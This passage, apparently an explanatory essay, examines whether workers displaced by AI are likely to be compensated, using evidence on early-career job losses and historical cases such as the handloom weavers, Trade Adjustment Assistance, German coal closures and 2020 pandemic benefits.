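# Will workers displaced by AI be compensated? What past industrial transitions suggest

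## What compensation means and why it is not automatic

New machines have often made a society richer and some of its members poorer. Displacement is the loss of a job or earnings because a machine, or now an artificial intelligence (AI) system, does the work instead. Compensation is the money, services or ownership that reaches people who lose from such a change, whether a government targets it at them or gives it to everyone. In 1821 the economist David Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to his *Principles of Political Economy*, giving up his earlier view that machines benefit every class. Governments have since created unemployment insurance, public pensions and retraining schemes, which soften the losses, though few of their founders were thinking mainly of machines.

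Suppose an innovation gains its owners 100 and costs a group of workers 40, leaving society 60 better off. If the owners paid the workers 40, the workers would be no worse off than before and the owners would still keep 60. If they paid 50, both groups would gain. Economists call a change that helps at least one person and harms nobody a Pareto improvement. The innovation is a Pareto improvement only if the owners actually pay the workers at least 40.

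In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test, now known as the Kaldor-Hicks test. On Kaldor's version, a change counts as an improvement if the winners could pay the losers in full and still gain, whether or not they do. On Hicks's version, it counts as an improvement if the losers could not have bribed the winners to give it up. Here the workers would offer at most 40 to stop the innovation and the owners would want at least 100, so it passes both versions, even if nobody compensates the workers for their loss of 40. Kaldor thought that whether the losers should be compensated was a political question, on which an economist had little to say as an economist.

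Nothing in the market closes that gap. Competition often harms people without giving them a claim on whoever undercut them, and a firm that paid the 40 voluntarily would bear a cost its rivals did not. The workers could bargain for the money only if they had some way to delay or block the innovation. A government can compel payment, but doing so costs money. If taxing the owners and running the scheme uses up 30 cents for every dollar the workers receive, delivering 40 costs 52. The owners would still keep 48, and they would lose their whole gain only if each dollar delivered cost 2.50, so waste is a poor reason to pay nothing in a case like this. The arithmetic also counts every dollar alike, though losing 40 may well hurt people who live on their wages more than gaining 100 pleases shareholders.

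### Four forms of compensation

The form of payment matters almost as much as the sum. Suppose ten workers in a community of a hundred people bear the loss of 40, at 4 each.

The cheapest way to compensate displaced workers fully is to target payments at them, such as severance money, wage top-ups or paid retraining. But it is hard to identify who qualifies. An official has to decide whether a machine eliminated a particular person's job, when the employer may also have lost a customer or moved a plant. People who were never hired have no dismissal to cite as evidence.

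Social insurance is compulsory public insurance against risks such as unemployment, sickness and old age. It avoids the argument about causes, because a laid-off worker draws unemployment benefit whether a machine or a recession caused the layoff. But the benefit usually replaces only part of the wage, for a limited time, and it stops when the worker takes a new job, even a much worse one. Eligibility also tends to depend on past earnings or contributions, which a new graduate does not have.

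A universal transfer goes to everyone and requires no proof of anything. It reaches the graduate. It is also a blunt instrument, because a flat payment large enough to restore 4 to each of the ten workers costs 400 across the community, four times what the innovation earned. Taxes on the ninety who lost nothing can recover much of that, so the net bill is smaller, but somebody must be willing to levy them. (Whether a state could still raise the revenue once machines do most of the work is a separate question.)

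Ownership shares give workers a right to the gains before they are displaced. If the workers had held 40% of the innovation from the start, their dividend would have been exactly 40, and they would not have had to file a claim. This income grows with the profits of automation, but it disappears if the profits do. It also helps only those who hold the shares when the gains arrive, and a worker's stake in her own employer is worth little if a different firm displaces her.

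All four forms replace income better than they replace anything else a job provided. A typesetter with twenty years in the trade, for example, could be paid the extra wage his skill earned, but money would not restore demand for that skill, and retraining would start him near the bottom of another trade. His standing among colleagues and neighbours is even harder to put a price on. An ownership share perhaps comes nearest to replacing what he lost, since an owner has a say as well as an income, but it would not give him a new skill.

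This is one reason why some economists would rather secure jobs than pay people for losing them. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, puts full employment ahead of cash payments. He would spend revenue from AI-driven productivity gains on creating jobs in caregiving, education and public services. A new job would make up for the loss of a role better than a cheque does, but it would do less for a fifty-year-old programmer who does not want to be a carer and would earn less as one.

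Countries already combine these forms in different ways. In *The Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism* (1990), the Danish sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen compared rich democracies partly by decommodification, the degree to which people can live decently without selling their labour. He scored it from the rules on pensions, sickness pay and unemployment benefit. In liberal regimes such as the United States, benefits are modest, many go only to the poor, and people rely on the market for the rest. Conservative regimes such as Germany's tie benefits to contributions and former earnings, so skilled workers who lose their jobs keep some of their status as well as some of their income. Social democratic regimes, of which Sweden is the usual example, offer generous benefits to all citizens. Real countries mix the types. A displaced worker with a long work record would do fairly well under a pure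 version of either of the last two, while a young person who never found a first job would have a firm claim to support only under the social democratic one.

### What AI has done to jobs so far

The evidence of late 2026 mostly concerns young people without a first job. Press coverage often fails to distinguish payroll records from employers' announcements and executives' predictions, but the payroll records deserve the most weight.

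The fullest data come from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Using its data to September 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, estimated a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software engineering and customer service. Their August 2026 revision, using data to June 2026, puts employment among young workers in exposed occupations 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with that of less-exposed workers of the same age. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and the economists found no displacement across the whole economy. The shortfall comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. It is concentrated in occupations where AI substitutes for human tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly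 assists.

It is less certain how much of this gap AI caused. The gap remains when the economists exclude technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they control for education. Some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The economists call their results descriptive, not causal, which seems right. Still, the gap has widened steadily over a year of rapid improvement in AI, which makes it hard to dismiss as an aftereffect of the pandemic.

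Two other American studies of graduates seem at first to disagree. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment among the most AI-exposed new graduates fell by 5 percentage points and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the government's monthly household survey and finds no spike in graduate unemployment in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not searching raises the unemployment rate by nearly two points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

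Both results can be true. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed, so her loss shows up in earnings data but not in unemployment figures. The survey results also average over all graduates, including those whose fields AI has hardly affected, so a fall confined to a few occupations could easily go unnoticed.

European evidence is similar. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), from the ifo Institute in Munich, reports that employment is falling among career starters in exposed occupations but is stable overall. The institute's president, Clemens Fuest, says that "those starting out in working life are the first to feel the change". *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, finds that in France permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Contract terminations have fallen too, and total employment at firms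 that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

Estimates of the total effect are less precise. Researchers from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, whose work Irwin and Brown describe, count about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million that the 2005 to 2019 trend would imply. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes of the gap. Direct reports of displacement are few. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, which the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned that summer. About 3%, or some forty people, said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion. The survey would probably miss jobs that employers never posted, because workers can hardly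 know about them.

Headline figures also help little, because one month's total cannot separate the effect of AI from everything else. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Official statistics have gaps too. At a Senate hearing in July, witnesses wanted occupations added to wage records and business surveys linked to actual hiring, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

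Announced cuts are more dramatic. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 75,321 layoffs announced by American employers in November, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of them, more than sixteen times the October figure, and for 142,393 between January and November, or 21% of all announced cuts, according to an account of the same data in the Chinese financial outlet 中财网 (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). The employers citing AI now include consumer goods makers and insurers as well as technology companies (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

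These figures can mislead in both directions. Announced cuts are only plans, and some take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% runs to 2030. Employers also choose which reason to give, and investors may like "AI" better than "weak sales". And 142,393 is less than one in a thousand of the roughly 160 million American payroll jobs. On the other hand, the 41% fall in all announced cuts this year is less reassuring than it looks. More than half of the fall came from government job cuts, which dropped by 92% from the very high level of 2025, while technology companies announced 16% more cuts than a year earlier.

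In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Most of that period is still ahead. Larry Fink of the investment firm BlackRock worried that the graduates of 2026 might face their highest unemployment in years, but Fairlie and Wu looked for this and did not find it. They also quote Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA, who calls talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". Amodei and Huang both sell the technology, so we can't use commercial interest to decide which of them to believe.

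### How fast displacement could come

Forecasters disagree widely about what comes next. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its AI timelines on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

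The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. From this they derive a speed-up of 1.7 times attributable to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. Several simple extrapolations then give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The reasoning is open to inspection, which is a strength, but it depends heavily on one uncertain measurement at one company. METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure between 1.3 and 3.

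In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also regard advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how fast it transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also doubt that success on tasks with checkable answers carries over to open-ended work, and report that in their own tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. Their position builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which Narayanan and Kapoor also counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

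The two forecasts partly concern different things. Lifland and colleagues predict when AI will reach a certain capability, while Kapoor and colleagues describe how it will spread through offices, hospitals and courts. AI able to do all white-collar work could exist in 2027 and still take a decade to displace most of the people who do that work now. Their main disagreement is whether AI that capable would also remove the obstacles to its adoption, by redesigning firms or founding rivals that never had employees. Current evidence can't settle this because the labour-market figures, though consistent with slow adoption so far, reflect the effects of weaker systems than the ones in dispute.

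How fast jobs disappear makes a large difference to compensation. Suppose 3% of the people in an occupation retire or leave each year. By not replacing them, employers can shrink the occupation by about a quarter over ten years without dismissing anybody, and the whole loss falls on young people who would otherwise have joined. The payroll data show a pattern close to this, and severance pay and contribution-based insurance don't cover that kind of loss. If the same quarter of jobs disappears in a single year, employers have to make nearly nine in ten of the cuts by dismissing people. Those workers can prove their loss and mostly qualify for benefits, but they all claim at once.

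The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation, argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* that uncertainty about pace is no excuse for failing to help workers today. The argument is strongest for social insurance, because most of its cost arises only if workers suffer losses. A universal payment costs money from its first day, so a government that doubts the faster forecast has more reason to hold back on it.

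## Who was compensated in earlier transitions, and how long it took

Britain industrialised first, and its best-documented losers were the handloom weavers. They had prospered in the late eighteenth century, when mechanical spinning made yarn cheap and plentiful and their pay rose because merchants needed more people to weave it. Between 1810 and 1820 close to a quarter of a million people wove by hand, many of them at home. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), a paper on what the period can teach about AI, describes how a smaller workforce on power looms replaced several hundred thousand skilled and well-paid artisans within a few decades. By 1850 fewer than 50,000 cotton weavers still worked by hand.

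*Hand-loom Weavers*, Hansard's record of an 1835 House of Commons debate, includes one weaver's account of his pay. In 1797 he earned 26 or 27 shillings a week, enough to buy 281 pounds of flour. In 1834 he earned 5s 6d, enough for 81 pounds, and worked two hours longer each day. Petitioners pick striking cases, and 1797 was among the trade's best years, but nobody in Parliament seriously disputed that weavers' pay had fallen. The cause was less clear, because pay had already fallen a long way by 1813, when Britain had only about 2,400 power looms. Plain weaving was easy to learn, and people kept entering the trade after it had stopped paying well. Power looms then kept pay from recovering.

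The weavers' main demand was a legal minimum wage, which Parliament refused them in 1808. William Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*, an early twentieth-century economic history, notes that many employers would have accepted one, because small firms with little capital were doing most of the price-cutting. In 1811 a Commons committee examined further petitions from Lancashire and Scotland. In its report, printed in Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c*, the committee lamented the distress but opposed any interference with the freedom of trade or with the terms on which people sold their labour. In 1827 the Select Committee on Emigration called the move from hand looms to power looms gradual but certain, and the remedy within its remit was to help people emigrate.

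In the 1830s a select committee recommended regulating wages, but the House refused again. According to Hansard, one member complained in July 1837 that the House had treated the weavers' petitions coldly, and another said that December that the subject had been before Parliament for five years without any redress. He described a survey of 876 weaving families who, after paying for rent, fuel, soap and candles, had 10½d a head each week for food and clothing, or 1½d a day.

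The economist Nassau Senior wrote much of a royal commission's 1841 report, which rejected a minimum wage and recommended cheaper food through freer trade, better schooling and a move into other work. Cunningham thought laissez-faire had too strong a hold for anyone to expect more. Silk weavers were still petitioning in 1844, when Lord Dalhousie, according to Hansard, told the Lords he was glad nobody had moved for another committee. In the 33 years from 1808 to 1841, the weavers got several inquiries but no minimum wage or lasting relief of their own. Destitute weavers could apply for parish relief under the Poor Law, like anyone else, but Parliament tightened those rules in 1834.

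Economic historians disagree about how many other workers shared this experience. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described Manchester's poor in the 1840s. Output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%, according to Allen's figures as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels' Pause* (2019). Allen argues that wages lagged because profits took a growing share of income until about 1840, after which wages caught up.

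Using newer data, Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, also finds that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output per worker, but by a smaller margin, and that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true because wages roughly kept pace with productivity when measured against the price of what workers made, but not when measured against the price of what they bought, such as food and housing. If Crafts is right, buyers of cheap cloth at home and abroad received much of the gain, and there was less extra profit from which to compensate anyone than Allen's account implies.

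### The owners Parliament did pay

A shortage of money can't fully explain how the weavers were treated, because in the same decade Parliament found £20 million to compensate slave owners. The Act of 28 August 1833 abolished slavery in most of the British Empire, and its full name, cited in *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43*, includes the words "for compensating the Persons hitherto entitled to the Services of such Slaves". According to Anson and Bennett, who studied the Bank of England's ledgers of the payments, the Act freed more than 800,000 people. None of the money went to them, and most had to keep working unpaid for their former owners for much of the week until 1838, under a system called apprenticeship.

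The £20 million was about 40% of the government's annual budget, according to an estimate in Quartz. The government borrowed most of it, and Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* (2020) explains that taxpayers finished paying off the debt only in 2015. Researchers at University College London have traced awards to 46,000 slave owners, according to their submission to the REF, Britain's assessment of university research. The average award was therefore roughly £435. The same £20 million divided among a quarter of a million handloom weavers would have been £80 each, more than five years' pay at 5s 6d a week. The Bank was making payments by 1835, two years after the Act.

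The owners were much better organised than the weavers. The planters and merchants, known as the West India interest, had members in both Houses of Parliament. One of them, John Gladstone, a slave owner and former chairman of the West India Association, helped to calculate the payments. Planters also controlled colonial assemblies that could have obstructed abolition, so the money bought cooperation that the government needed. Few weavers could vote even after the Reform Act of 1832, they worked in scattered households, and until 1824 the law banned them from combining to raise wages. If they stopped work, manufacturers could replace them with power looms.

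The legal difference may have mattered as much. In 1833 the state abolished something its own law treated as property. Governments commonly pay when they take property but rarely when competition ruins a trade. The owners could also prove what they had lost, since the colonies already kept registers of enslaved people. On this view, the weavers would have gone unpaid no matter how well they had organised.

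But Parliament also decided what counted as property. An Elizabethan statute had let magistrates set wages and had restricted many trades to people who had served an apprenticeship. When workers tried to enforce those rights, Parliament repealed the wage clauses in 1813 and the apprenticeship clauses in 1814. The weavers had something close to a legal claim but lacked the votes to keep it. Enslaved people had by far the strongest moral claim, but they could not vote, and the law did not recognise them as owners even of their own labour.

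### From the first factories to the first insurance laws

Social insurance gave workers a claim to compensation that did not depend on owning anything, but it took a long time to arrive. The starting dates in the table are rough, and an economic historian could reasonably move any of them by twenty years.

| Country | Industrialisation begins | First social insurance law | Lag in years | First national unemployment insurance law | Lag in years |
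|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | about 1840 | 1883 (sickness) | 43 | 1927 | 87 |
| Britain | about 1780 | 1911 (sickness and unemployment) | 131 | 1911 | 131 |
| Sweden | about 1870 | 1913 (pensions) | 43 | 1934 | 64 |
| United States | about 1820 | 1935 (pensions and unemployment) | 115 | 1935 | 115 |

Some of these entries make a country's protection of workers look stronger than it was. Britain's 1911 Act insured only about two and a quarter million workers against unemployment, in trades such as shipbuilding and engineering. Sweden's 1934 law subsidised voluntary funds that trade unions ran. The American dates omit earlier state laws on industrial accidents and Wisconsin's 1932 unemployment law.

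Germany introduced social insurance early because Otto von Bismarck hoped to draw workers away from the socialists, but it took another 44 years to insure them against unemployment. Unemployment is the risk that matters most to a displaced worker, and it is also harder to insure than sickness or old age. Those affect people at fairly predictable rates, while unemployment affects many people at once, when contributions are falling.

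Lags counted from the start of industrialisation overstate how slowly governments can act. Nobody had thought of unemployment insurance in 1780, and later industrialisers could copy what earlier ones had invented. Counting from a crisis gives much shorter intervals. Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935, six years after the American stock market crashed. But states then had to set up their schemes and build up reserves, and most paid no unemployment benefit until 1938 or later, most of a decade after the Depression began.

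### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The closest modern precedent for paying people displaced by a particular economic change is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), an American programme. David McDonald, the president of the steelworkers' union, proposed the idea in 1954 to a presidential commission on trade, which voted it down 16 to 1. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) describes how John F. Kennedy then took up the proposal as a senator, which helped him win union support for his presidential campaign. The Trade Expansion Act of 1962 gave the president authority to cut tariffs and, as part of the same bargain, provided help to workers who lost their jobs as a result.

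Together with ordinary unemployment insurance, the help could replace up to 75% of a worker's previous wage for a year, with another 26 weeks for people in training. But a worker had to show that a trade agreement had caused imports to rise and that those imports were the major cause of the job loss. Congress had tightened the wording during negotiations, and the tariff commission that judged the claims interpreted it even more strictly. The commission received 26 petitions in about the first six years and approved none. The first approvals came in November 1969, seven years after the Act.

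Unions had traded their consent for a promise, and the government could cut tariffs whether or not workers were paid. I think this also best explains the programme's later history, which Leibenluft describes as a series of expansions and retreats. Congress loosened the eligibility rules in 1974, when the president again wanted new powers to negotiate trade deals, and officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. Claims rose sharply in 1980. The Reagan administration then cut the allowances and judged petitions more strictly, and the approval rate fell from 81% to below 15% within a year. Democrats won another expansion in 2002 in return for votes on trade. The largest expansion since the 1970s came in 2009, during a deep recession, when service workers became eligible for the first time.

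By the 1970s unions were calling the programme "burial insurance" and preferred to stop the imports. Business groups and conservatives suspected it would pay workers trade had not harmed, or grow into a larger welfare state. Displaced workers were its natural defenders, but they were scattered and no longer had the workplaces where they might have organised.

*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained* (Hyman, 2018) describes how a claim worked in the programme's later decades. Three or more workers, their employer, their union or a state job centre could file a petition. An investigator in Washington, who could demand the firm's confidential records, then checked whether the firm had lost sales because of imports, shifted production abroad, or (from 2002) lost business as a supplier or customer of a firm in either position. Approval covered everyone the plant laid off within a three-year window.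 Those workers could get their training costs paid for up to three years and draw extended unemployment benefit while they trained.

Petitions to the programme between 1974 and 2016 covered an estimated 8.2 million workers, and officials approved about 63% of them. An earlier evaluation that Hyman cites found that only 25% to 45% of the workers offered benefits took them up. If those rates held throughout, about 16% to 28% of the workers covered by petitions received help. This estimate excludes workers for whom nobody filed a petition.

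The Trade Adjustment Assistance programme stopped certifying new workers on 1 July 2022, when a termination clause in the 2015 law that had last renewed it took effect. The Department of Labor may not accept new petitions or rule on pending ones, though workers who were already certified and had lost their jobs by that date may still qualify for benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers*. The programme had served more than five million people since 1974, but only 6,886 took part in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the fact sheet *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024). A bill to revive it, listed on LegiScan as the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), has 29 sponsors, all Democrats, and went to the House Ways and Means Committee in March 2026. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in January unless both chambers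 pass it first.

### What the China shock showed

TAA faced its hardest test after 2000, when Chinese exports surged. The United States granted China permanent normal trade relations that year, and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) describes the upheaval in places that depended on industries such as textiles and furniture. Leibenluft cites an estimate by Autor, Dorn and Hanson that up to two million jobs disappeared. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

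In an earlier paper, *The China Syndrome*, the same three economists measured where the public money went. They divided the country into 722 commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, and compared zones whose industries faced more Chinese competition with those that faced less. To separate the effect of China's growth from changes in American demand, they used China's exports to eight other rich countries. For each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, annual wage income fell by about $549 per working-age adult, and total government transfers rose by $58 per resident.

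TAA accounted for 23 cents of that $58. The figure is imprecise, because the economists had TAA payments only by state and had to apportion them among the zones, but it would have to be many times too low to change the conclusion. Disability insurance rose by about $8, more than thirty times as much, and medical benefits by $18. The economists estimate that about one in ten of the people who lost work went on to disability benefit. To qualify, people have to prove that they cannot work, which gives them good reason not to look for a job afterwards. So the United States did spend money on people who lost from Chinese trade, mostly through programmes for the sick, the old and the poor. Even allowing for the different denominators, the transfers fell far short of the lost wages.

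Few people moved away from the exposed zones. The competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), by Autor and colleagues, finds that employment and income per head were still lower there in 2019. A programme built around adjustment was based on the assumption that workers would move into growing industries, and many did not.

### Did the help work for those who got it?

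For decades most evaluations concluded that it did not. In the best-known, completed for the Department of Labor in 2012, the research firm Mathematica estimated the programme's net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. But people who enrol in two years of retraining differ from people who don't, often in ways surveys don't record, and these trainees returned to the labour market during or just after the Great Recession.

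Hyman avoided the first problem by comparing workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones. Supervisors assign each petition to an investigator, and some investigators approve far more petitions from the same industry than others do, so similar workers could have different odds of approval depending only on who handled their case. Hyman followed about 300,000 displaced workers through census records. Workers who retrained gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they studied, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not retrain. Roughly a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from being in work more often.

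The yearly advantage shrank to zero by the end of the decade, perhaps because the skills went out of date. Hyman estimates the programme's rate of return at 0% to 9.1%, so it may have done little better than break even, although he regards the range as a lower bound. His method measures the effect on workers whose approval depended on the investigator, and provides little evidence about people with overwhelming or hopeless cases. A later version of the study, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained* (2022), reports the same headline results.

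Wage insurance, a smaller part of TAA, was even more cost-effective. It paid older workers part of the difference when their new job paid less than their old one. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just above and just below the age limit of 50. According to Leibenluft's summary, eligible workers earned about $18,000 more over four years, and the scheme raised more government revenue than it cost.

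From this, I think TAA's main fault was that it reached too few workers. There is some evidence that this also mattered politically. Leibenluft describes a study of the 2004 election by the political scientist Yotam Margalit, who found that job losses to foreign competition reduced the incumbent party's vote more than other job losses did, especially where officials had denied more of the workers' applications. Under an AI version of TAA, it would be harder to prove why workers lost their jobs. An investigator could compare a firm's falling sales with rising imports, but nobody keeps comparable records of the tasks that firms hand to software. Leibenluft concludes that workers displaced by AI should get most of their help from programs open to all displaced workers, whatever the cause, with targeted support as a supplement.

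### Coal in Germany

Germany's coal workers came much closer to full compensation. West Germany employed about 600,000 people in hard-coal mining in 1957, and the last pit closed in December 2018. For most of that time, governments subsidised the mines to slow their decline, and older miners could leave early on an allowance that lasted until their pension began. In 2007 the federal government, the coal states, the mining company and the union agreed to close the last mines in 2018 without compulsory redundancies.

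In 2020 parliament passed a similar settlement for lignite (brown coal) and for coal-fired power stations, which must all close by 2038. Workers aged 58 or over who lose their jobs can draw an allowance for up to five years until they retire, and the state makes up the reduction in their pensions. The affected regions can receive up to €40 billion for railways, research institutes and other investment. About 20,000 people worked directly in lignite, so the regional money alone is around €2 million per job, though very little of it goes to the workers. Some of it will pay for projects the regions would have wanted anyway.

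This was possible partly because the workers were few, nearly all had a strong union, and they lived close together in regions where mainstream parties feared losing votes to the far right. Unions, employers, environmental groups and the regions had all sat on the commission that drew up the plan. Because the state was closing the industry by choice, nobody had to prove the cause of a layoff, and the state could set a date late enough for many workers to reach retirement first. As in 1833, property owners also did well, and the law set aside €4.35 billion for the two main lignite companies. Compensation for coal was expensive per job but took a small share of the budget, and that share would not be small for office work.

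### The pandemic benefits of 2020

The United States moved quickly to compensate unemployed workers in 2020. President Trump declared a national emergency over Covid-19 on 13 March and signed the CARES Act two weeks later, after the Senate passed it 96 to 0. The Act added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit, extended benefits by 13 weeks, and created a separate payment for the self-employed and others not covered by ordinary unemployment insurance. Most states began paying the supplement within about a month, though millions of people waited longer, and the new scheme for the self-employed was slower. Most recipients could get more than they had earned at work.

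Congress had no time to build a new payment system and didn't need one, because the law of 1935 had already given every state an unemployment office with wage records and a way to send out money. It chose a flat $600 because those offices' old computers could not easily calculate a percentage of each person's wage. Governments had ordered many of the closures, and few people blamed the workers who lost their jobs. Employers who hoped to rehire their staff had no reason to object to the payments. Legislators also expected the emergency to be short and could borrow very cheaply.

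The speed contributed to fraud, which government auditors later estimated took at least $100 billion from the pandemic schemes. The $600 supplement expired at the end of July 2020, after four months, even though unemployment was still high. Congress later brought back a $300 version, but about half the states withdrew from it before it ended in September 2021, with many governors arguing that it discouraged work. A worker displaced by AI would need support for longer than a furloughed waiter did, and legislators could not assume that the old job would come back.

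### Measured against the forecasts for AI

If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI able to do all white-collar work could arrive before 2028, the slower routes to compensation would all take too long. Even if firms then took a full decade to adopt it, as slower forecasts of its spread would suggest, most of the displacement would be over by about 2038, and the shortest lag in the table is 43 years. If Congress passed a new programme in 2027 and it moved at the pace of TAA, it would approve its first claims in 2034. If help took as long as it did in the Depression, when about nine years passed between the crash and the first unemployment benefit in most states, people who lost their jobs in 2027 would wait until about 2036. Germany's coal settlement took effect faster, but it depended on the state being able to set the closing date.

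Only the 2020 benefits arrived quickly enough for the faster forecast, and they were paid through offices that had existed for 85 years. In a rapid displacement, the first money would probably go to people whom existing schemes can already identify by their wage records. The young workers who seem to be losing most so far often have no such record. The emergency scheme of 2020 helped some people in that position. It covered those who were about to start a job but lost it because of the pandemic, including graduates whose offers were withdrawn, but it did not cover graduates who had never received an offer.

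## Unrest, the vote and war

The handloom weavers had few votes, and manufacturers could replace them if they stopped work. People in that position could still frighten the rich by threatening to revolt. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a theory of democracy on that threat. It explains how poor people might obtain lasting payments from an elite that does not want to make them.

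### Why an elite would extend the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Our Argument*, distinguish two kinds of political power. De facto power is what a group can do to others by force. De jure power is what a group gets from political institutions, as when an election puts a party in government. The poor outnumber the rich, but they have de facto power only occasionally, when they can organise and the elite is weak, such as during a slump or after a lost war.

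The formal model appears in an earlier paper, *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000). A rich elite sets taxes. In some years the poor majority can overthrow the elite and seize the country's capital stock, though the fighting destroys part of it. The elite will pay transfers to the poor while the danger lasts, but the poor know that nothing binds it to keep paying afterwards. If the elite extends the vote, the poor majority sets taxes itself, even in years when it poses no threat.

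In an example with invented numbers, everyone looks 20 years ahead and values each year equally. A revolt would leave the poor better off by 20 a year after subtracting the damage, or 400 in total. Taxes can raise at most 30 a year for them, because at higher rates the rich would move their income out of reach. If the poor can threaten revolt now but in only one year in ten afterwards, transfers paid under threat would bring them 30 this year and an average of 3 in each of the next 19, or 87 in total, so they would rather revolt. The vote would bring them 30 every year, or 600 in total, so they would accept it.

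If the poor can threaten revolt in four years out of five, the same transfers are worth up to 486, and the elite can buy them off without giving up power. Transfers become large enough to do this when the poor can threaten revolt in about two years out of three. A well-organised working class is therefore less likely to win the vote than a badly organised one, and more likely to receive money without it. Acemoglu and Robinson offer this as a reason why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a democracy.

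The elite may also use force, and will do so if it costs less than the cheapest concession that would prevent a revolt. When threats are rare, that concession is the vote, which costs the elite 600. The elite therefore extends the vote if force would cost 700 in soldiers, wrecked property and lost trade, but represses if it would cost 500. When threats are frequent, transfers worth slightly more than 400 are enough to prevent a revolt, so the elite makes them rather than use force at a cost of 500. Inequality makes revolt more tempting for the poor, but it also makes democracy more expensive for the rich.

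The model treats all the poor as a single player. It assumes that rebels can exclude anyone who stayed at home from the spoils, so nobody leaves the fighting to others. It also assumes that an elite can't take the vote back after granting it. Both assumptions often fail in practice.

### Threshing machines and the Reform Act

Britain in 1830 is a good test because a machine helped cause the unrest. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. Horse-drawn machines made each worker about five times as productive. From August, labourers burned barns, attacked local authorities and broke machines in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, often in the name of an invented leader, Captain Swing.

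Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning threshing machines, added the machines recorded in farm surveys, and matched them to riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a machine and 13.6% in the rest. That gap alone doesn't show that the machines caused the riots, since farmers may have avoided buying them where they expected trouble, or the parishes with machines may also have had some other grievance.

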